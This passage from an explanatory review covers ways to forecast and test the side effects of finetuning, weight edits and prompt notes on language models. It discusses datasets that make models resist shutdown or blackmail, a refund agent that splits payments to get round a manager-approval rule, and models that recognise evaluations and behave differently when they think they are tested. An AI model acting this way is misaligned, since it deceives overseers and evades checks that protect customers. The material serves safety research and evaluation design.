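Another problem is that MAGIC's predictions get worse as more data is removed. They are clearly worse by the time 20% is missing, but predicting the effect of a whole finetuning set would mean removing all of it. The experiments also start from a model that has already trained on the data. MAGIC is therefore better suited to deciding which examples to drop from the next training run than to predicting the effects of the first.

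### Imitating training inside the model

Another approach needs less compute because it treats the whole dataset as a single shift in the model's internal activity. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use it in *From Data to Behavior*, where they call the forecasting task Data2Behavior. They tested their method on data designed to hide its effect. For example, a language model told to love pandas answered unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the researchers removed anything that seemed to mention pandas. Finetuning on such answers can still pass on the preference.

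The forecast needs no training:

1. The existing model reads each training example, and the program records the vector at the last token in every layer.
2. The program averages these vectors over the dataset, which gives one summary vector h for each layer.
3. While the model answers test questions, such as "What is your favourite animal?", the program replaces its activity a in each layer with a + αh, where α is a scaling factor.
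4. The share of answers that name the panda is the forecast.

These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as percentages of answers that name the subject:

| Subject | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the method reliably captures the direction and size of the change. The table supports this for pandas and the UK. The predicted direction is also right for Reagan, but the predicted 22% is far below the actual 98%. The predicted direction is wrong for New York. Forecasting a rise every time, without looking at the data, would have got the same three directions right.

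The fall in New York's rate had little to do with the hidden preference, since finetuning on control data without that preference lowered the rate even further, to 0.8%. The method may therefore have detected a real push towards New York that was outweighed by a larger effect of finetuning. A developer still needs to know about the larger effect, because people will use the finished model.

### Could anyone have chosen the scaling factor in advance?

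The forecast depends on α, and Wang and colleagues describe how they chose it in two ways. In the main text, they write that they tried values from 0 to 8 and selected "the best result". If "best" means closest to the outcome, nobody could choose α before training. If it means the largest rise, a developer could, but the forecast could never be lower than the starting rate, because α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. The method would therefore miss any fall like New York's.

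The paper's appendix describes choosing the largest α at which the model still writes coherently. A developer could do this without knowing the outcome, and the forecast could then go down as well as up. But the appendix adds that α was also chosen to maximise expression of the hidden trait, and it gives no exact test for coherence.

The two rules give the same α in the cases where the paper reports results for several values. With a summary of 32 examples, Reagan's rate was 18.8% at α = 1, 21.4% at α = 2 and 3.2% at α = 3, where the model produced repetitive nonsense. So 2 was both the value with the largest rise and the highest at which the output was still coherent. This makes it less likely that the researchers picked the value that matched the outcome, at least for Reagan, where no value came close to matching it.

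A deeper weakness is that the method has no rule relating α to the amount of training. Training on 8,747 examples should have a much larger effect than training on four, but because h is an average, computing it from four examples gave nearly the same forecast for Reagan as computing it from 256.

Wang and colleagues also record a forecast as zero if it differs from the starting rate by less than a threshold, which varies with the model and task. All the forecasts for the control data are zeros of this kind, so the published figures don't show how far harmless data moved the model. A fairer test would set α and the threshold using datasets whose effects are known, then apply both unchanged to new ones.

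In another experiment, the researchers forecast how often the model would give unsafe answers to 200 prompts designed to get round its safeguards. Before training, the rate was 40.75%. Training on harmless instructions that never mentioned safety raised it to 44.85%, against a forecast of 52.1%. Training on harmless instructions that discussed safety raised it to 41.85%, against a forecast of 47.25%. The method correctly predicted which dataset would raise the rate more, but it overestimated both increases.

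Subtracting the summary is a useful check because it should push the model the opposite way. For the instructions about safety, subtracting twice the summary raised the unsafe rate to 48%, slightly more than adding it did. Some of the forecast rise may come from disturbing the model's activity, regardless of what the data contains. Disturbance can't explain all of it, because adding random vectors lowered the rate to about 36%, and subtracting the other dataset's summary hardly changed it. A summary of neutral text would be a closer control than random vectors.

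### Measuring the data against a named trait

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, also uses the model's internal activity but starts from a trait, such as malice, flattery or making things up, instead of a dataset. For each trait, they prompted a model to show it and to avoid it, then subtracted the average activity in the second case from that in the first to get a vector v that points in the direction of the trait.

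To screen a dataset, they compared each training answer y with the answer y′ that the model would have given to the same prompt x:

score = average of [h(x, y) − h(x, y′)] · v

A high score means the training answers lie further in the direction of the trait than the model's own answers. Across many finetuning sets, this score correlated strongly with how much of the trait the models showed after training.

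The subtraction is an advantage over Wang and colleagues' summary, which includes everything the training examples have in common with ordinary text. The score also needs no scaling factor. However, it only ranks datasets. To predict whether 5% or 50% of answers will flatter the user, a developer must first finetune on several datasets and compare their scores with the resulting rates. The score also covers only traits for which someone has made a vector, so a vector for malice might not predict that a model will start to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

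### Reading the data and guessing

A person or a language model can forecast side effects by reading the data, without access to the weights, but some data contains very few visible clues. GPT-4o found no sign of the preference in Wang and colleagues' datasets, even though its instructions named the preference and explained that subtle patterns could carry it.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, published by the research organisation Transluce in November 2026, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues ran a larger test with newer models. They asked machine-learning researchers to read ordinary-looking finetuning datasets and choose which of eight behaviours each would cause. The options included encouraging drunk driving, threatening the user and resisting shutdown. Each researcher saw ten examples from a dataset and could open the full set of about 150. After the team excluded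 four people who failed an attention check, 168 forecasts from 21 researchers remained, covering 64 datasets.

The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86%. Guessing scores so highly with eight options because every dataset caused at least one behaviour besides its target, and the organisers decided after the study to accept any of them. Under the original scoring, only the target counted:

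| | Any behaviour the dataset caused (%) | Target behaviour only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 12.5 |
| Researchers | 63 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86 | 57 |

The original scoring is more informative, because 67% of the datasets made the model resist shutdown. A forecaster who always predicted shutdown resistance, without reading anything, would have beaten the researchers under the wider scoring. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the target, it had usually predicted shutdown resistance, which accounts for most of its extra correct answers. Its lead over the researchers is still large under either scoring. The researchers probably did slightly better than chance. Their margin was 13 points under the wider scoring, with a 95% interval about 14 points wide. They were also right more often when they felt more confident.

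The test was easier than a developer's task in one important respect, because every dataset had a side effect and the forecasters knew it was on the list. A developer also has to recognise harmless data, and the study doesn't measure how often forecasters would raise false alarms. But the organisers deliberately included many datasets whose side effects other language models had failed to predict, so accuracy on ordinary data could be higher.

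Even a perfect reader of the data would make some wrong predictions, because the outcome varies between training runs. When Ye and colleagues repeated the finetuning on another 540 datasets, only 66% clearly produced their target behaviour again. Most of the rest had weak effects.

Ye and colleagues also had a language model make four open-ended guesses about each of the 540 datasets. They compared the guesses with 18 behaviours they had tested. In 19% of cases, a guess matched a behaviour that the dataset caused, and in 7% of cases, it matched one that the dataset didn't cause. The guesses were therefore informative, but a developer who followed them up would spend much of the effort on effects that never appear.

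### Choosing a forecast

| Method | Cost | What the developer needs first | Could it reveal an effect nobody chose to test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Three to five training runs for each measure | A completed training run and a differentiable measure | No |
| Adding a summary of the data | 10–27% of the time that finetuning takes | The weights, test questions and a scaling factor | Only if a test question happens to bring it out |
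| Persona vectors | Running the model on the data, without training | The weights and a named trait | No |
| Reading the data | A few minutes per dataset, or a few calls to a model | The data | Yes, through open-ended guesses |

MAGIC takes a lot of compute to produce a single answer, but each pass covers every training example, so it is efficient when one measure matters and there are thousands of examples to judge. If the shop cared only about whether its agent involves a manager in large refunds, it could use one pass to rank every old chat in its training data. That pass would not show whether the same chats also made the agent ruder.

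Adding a summary of the data could reveal unexpected effects if the developer analysed the answers differently. The altered model writes ordinary text, so the developer could compare its answers with the baseline's on a wide range of prompts and have a language model propose differences, as Pope and colleagues did with finished models. The developer would still need to check any difference after real training, given how wrong the forecast for New York was.

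Open-ended reading is the easiest way to get ideas about what to test. The shop could ask a model for ten possible side effects of its handbook, write a few questions about each, and finetune a small model to see which ones appear. Ye and colleagues selected datasets for their effects on a model with 1.7 billion weights, and 82% also had the intended effect on one with 14 billion, which gives some support for using a small model. But that figure doesn't measure how often a large model develops side effects that a small one lacks. A trial on a small model is also least dependable for the side effects that readers are most likely to miss. When language models had predicted a side effect correctly, it appeared in all five of the other models tested for 84% of the datasets, compared with 53% when none had predicted it.

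## What can these tests miss?

A shop that tests every change before committing it can still end up with an untested agent, because the changes accumulate. Suppose the agent already follows the rule that refunds over $200 need a manager's approval, and the staff are considering two more notes, "Pay refunds of $200 or less immediately" and "You may pay a refund in several parts." They send 100 requests for refunds above $200 to each version of the agent and count how many it pays without a manager's approval.

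| Notes added | Large refunds paid without a manager |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| Immediate payment | 2 |
| Payment in parts | 3 |
| Both | 61 |

With both notes, the agent starts to refund a $340 coat as two payments of $170. The *interaction* between two items is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects leave out:

interaction(a, b) = D(a and b) − D(a) − D(b) = 59 − 0 − 1 = 58 points

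A gate that tests one entry at a time would catch this only if one note was already in the store when the other was tested and the replayed cases included large refunds.

An interaction can also be negative, as when the handbook and a note both contain the refund rule. Deleting either one alone then changes nothing, so the staff could conclude that neither matters.

Such overlap could explain a result from Google DeepMind. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three traits of a finetuned Gemini model: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. They traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the model that wrote the training answers. Having a different model answer some small sets of prompts removed these two traits, but dropping those prompts from the training data did not. The remaining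 answers probably carried the same traits, while the replacements counteracted them. Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples are responsible.

### Too many combinations to test

Twenty pieces of knowledge have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible subsets, and testing them all at a minute each would take about two years. Testing the baseline, each piece individually and all 190 pairs takes only 211 runs, or about three and a half hours, but it misses any harm that depends on three or more pieces together.

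*Shapley values*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, give each item a share of the total effect. The tester adds the items one at a time in a random order, records how much each changes the score, and averages over many orders. The two notes have only two possible orders. The note about immediate payment adds 0 points if added first and 58 if added second, so its share is 29. The other note's share is 30. Two notes that independently caused 29 and 30 points of harm would get the same shares, so Shapley values can show which items matter but not which combination to avoid.

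Random subsets are better for finding dangerous combinations. If a coin toss decides whether each item is included, a given pair appears together in a quarter of the subsets. Ten subsets have a 94% chance of including that pair at least once, but only a 27% chance of including a given group of five. When the model behaves badly with a subset, the staff can remove items a few at a time to find the cause. Estimating the effect of every pair takes at least 211 subsets, unless most of the interactions are close to zero. That can still be done in an afternoon if the items are notes in a prompt, but if they are in the training data, a separate model must be trained for each subset.

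Effects can also add up across many items, even when each item's effect is far too small to test separately. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), a preliminary note, describes training models to continue lists of random numbers. Long and Paulo estimated how much each number would push the model towards naming a certain animal as its favourite, then trained a new copy while ignoring the numbers that pushed the other way. This changed the copy's favourite animal. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between runs with different random seeds or data orders, so a list of harmful items from one run may not apply to the next.

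### Hundreds of edits in a row

Each new edit to a model's weights starts from weights that earlier edits have changed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 in 20 rounds of 100. The edits and the model's general language abilities held up in the early rounds, so a developer who checked the model after 500 edits would have had little reason to stop. Both deteriorated rapidly after the tenth round and had almost entirely collapsed by the twentieth.

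They link the collapse to a small part of the weights. A weight matrix is a sum of simple mappings, each of which turns one input direction into one output direction with a certain strength. Keeping only the strongest mappings, which made up 5% of the total strength, recovered about 63% of the model's original performance. Small disturbances to the strongest mappings also did the most damage. By the twentieth round, the edits had rotated some of these mappings' directions by almost 90 degrees. Their remedy, REVIVE, removes the part of each edit that touches the strongest mappings. With REVIVE, MEMIT still had an edit success rate of 83% on zsRE after 10,000 edits.

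The same edits can work together and fail one at a time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both broke down on Llama 3 after about 2,000 successive edits, whereas calculating 10,000 edits jointly still worked. They prove upper limits on how much the weights can grow after t edits, where c and d are constants:

| Way of editing | Largest possible growth |
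|---|---|
| One at a time, ignoring earlier edits | c × t |
| One at a time, protecting earlier edits | d × (1 + log t) |
| All edits calculated jointly | d |

After 10,000 edits, the second limit is about ten times the third. These are worst cases, but the weights in their experiments grew in the same order. Their own method accepts edits as they arrive and reaches the joint solution each time. It requires the developer to keep the original weights, and the match is exact only if edits to one layer don't affect the edits to another. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B on CounterFact, in percent:

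| Edits so far | Gives the new answer | Gives it to a rewording | Keeps other answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

Liu and colleagues describe this as high performance on all the editing measures, but the fourth column doesn't seem to support that. Even after the first 1,000 edits, the model kept few of the answers that should not have changed. Its MMLU score hardly moved, so a developer who watched only that general exam would have missed the problem.

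An editing method that preserves a model's general abilities through many short edits may also fail to do so when the edits are longer. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that its method, MOSE, preserved Llama 3's general abilities through 500 successive edits to single facts. When *ManiEdit* (2026) tested MOSE on Qwen2.5-7B with edits written as free text, accuracy on three language tasks fell substantially by 200 edits and was near zero by 500. With two other methods, accuracy was near zero after 100 edits. The MOSE results came from different models, so the longer text may not fully explain the difference.

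Storing the edits apart from the main weights may help. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes only selected entries in a separate memory that holds a vector for each of many short word sequences. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, though its score fell more on one task than on the others. The method works only for models with such a memory. For other models, the developer can rerun general and neighbouring questions at intervals and save a copy of the weights each time. Going back to a saved copy means redoing every edit made since.

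### After the next round of training

A change can pass every test and then fade when the developer trains the model on something else. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more compassionate towards animals. They trained one copy on about 3,000 generated documents that linked concern for animals with good results, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A judge model marked the copies' answers to 26 questions about topics such as farming, wildlife and city planning. The researchers then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

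| Ordinary examples seen afterwards | Trained on documents (%) | Trained on questions and answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The advantage of the documents shrank from 36 points to half a point, partly because the other copy's score rose. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the format of the ordinary examples raised it. To find out whether either copy kept any extra compassion, they would have to give the same 5,000 examples to a copy that had never seen the animal material. The original gap is also hard to interpret, because the first copy trained on about 27 times as much relevant text. In a separate experiment with a placebo, documents about animals led to a score of 55.7% and documents about urban density to 44.8%, a gap of only 11 points.

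An earlier study, *Alignment Pretraining*, found that the effects of similar documents lasted through later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the results differ because the earlier researchers added their documents before the model had learned to follow instructions. But in another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh also started with a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and ordinary finetuning still greatly reduced its compassion scores. Reinforcement learning for general helpfulness did not, so the kind of later training also seems to matter.

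Later training can also make a change harmful, as when Jose and Stastny's models ended up worse because of a belief that had looked well established. The best check is to give the baseline and changed versions the same later training and measure the behavioural difference again. This requires two more training runs and another round of tests, and the result applies only to that training. The shop could keep a rule like the refund limit in the prompt, where later training can't erase it, and pay for the extra text on every call. Training could still change how well the agent follows the rule.

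### When the knowledge is about testing

Some pieces of knowledge can change how a model behaves in the test but not in real use. Suppose the shop's handbook mentions that head office sends practice customers every Monday. After training on it, the agent might handle Monday's requests more carefully. Its test score could rise from 80% to 95% while real customers still get the right treatment 80% of the time.

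Developers often look for this problem by checking whether a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. A low count can mislead, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the share of cases in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

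To study awareness of being evaluated that a model doesn't put into words, Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 27 billion weights to signal it with a symbol. They used SDF with about 164,000 documents about a fictitious family of models that add the symbol to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most remarks about testing from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol. When told in the prompt that the conversation was not an evaluation, the model added the symbol to fewer than 1% of its answers on every set of questions. When told that it was one, the model added the symbol much more often on most sets.

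The researchers then tried to predict the symbol before it appeared, using the model's internal activity. They tested linear probes, a tool that translates internal activity into likely words, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about such activity. They built all three on the original model, which had not learned what the symbol meant. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best versions had median scores of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63, respectively, over four sets of questions. The tools are therefore weak detectors even in a fairly easy case. However, the researchers tested only one model, and its symbol is a trained habit that may not match every kind of awareness. The model responded much more to questions that looked like exam questions than to signs that someone was testing its intentions.

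How much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour is also uncertain. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about testing changed how often models acted covertly, but they also cite one in which doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models.

As a remedy, Cam (2026) suggests in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* that companies filter details of specific tests, training environments and oversight methods from the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models. Cam, who works with the research group Geodesic, expects this to be somewhat useful for catching failures in the short term, but says the reasons rest heavily on intuition and that experiments should come before any formal recommendation.

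The main drawback is that a model with little knowledge of AI safety research is a poor assistant for it, and would probably give worse advice to policymakers too. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) suggests that a developer could filter the data, check that the resulting model is safe, and only then finetune it on the research. But the finetuned model would have the knowledge that the filter was meant to exclude, so the earlier safety tests might no longer apply to it.

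Filtering may also fail to keep a model unaware that it is being tested, since the model can recognise a test from the test itself. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker describes a training run in which awareness of evaluation rose even though the researchers had first removed every example that showed it. This is only indirect evidence against Cam's proposal, because the filter removed examples of awareness rather than facts about tests.

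*Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance* argues that developers should instead aim for a model that behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A developer can measure this by running each task twice, once with a prompt that describes it as a test and once with a prompt that describes it as real work. A small difference in behaviour is reassuring only if the model believes both descriptions.

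### Looking for differences without a list

Each test covers only the behaviour that its prompts bring out and its scores can record, so a model that behaves normally in tests may still behave differently elsewhere. Pope and colleagues used open-ended comparison on the model that had unlearned Harry Potter. In this method, one language model proposes differences in behaviour and another checks them, so researchers don't have to choose which behaviour to test in advance.

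Pope and colleagues also tested whether the method finds known differences. They told one copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with an ordinary copy on prompts about other traits. In all 144 runs, at least one confirmed difference matched the persona, though on average only 65% of the groups of prompts revealed it. The researchers had picked personas that show up clearly in free text, so subtler changes will be harder to find.

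The method has also found changes that a company hadn't documented. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on real users' prompts. They found that the newer version used tables much more often, and a direct count confirmed that it did so in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the older version.

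In another of their experiments, the method missed the main change. They examined a model that had learned in finetuning to assume that the user is a woman. The comparison showed that the model's answers had become shorter, less detailed and less accurate, but it didn't reveal the assumption. Few of the prompts were likely to bring the assumption out, and the model never stated it in its answers. More suitable prompts might have revealed it, but a tester would need to suspect something like it to write them.

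Comparing the models' internal activity could help in such cases, as it helped the agent in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The comparison reveals much less when the training data includes ordinary text. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends internal comparison to models with different designs, and recommends it as a first step whose results other methods must confirm. Both approaches need access to the models' internals, which a shop that rents its model from another company won't have.

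Rare behaviour is hard to find with any of these methods. Kempf and colleagues also studied a model finetuned on risky financial advice, and the comparison detected harmful advice that appeared on only 3.4% of ordinary prompts. Someone who tried 20 such prompts would have had an even chance of seeing none. If a behaviour never appears in 500 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 600 cases in 100,000 conversations. The shop could keep the baseline version after committing a change and run a sample of real messages through both versions each month. This requires little more than the extra computation and some staff time to check the differences, but customers will sometimes encounter a problem before the staff do.
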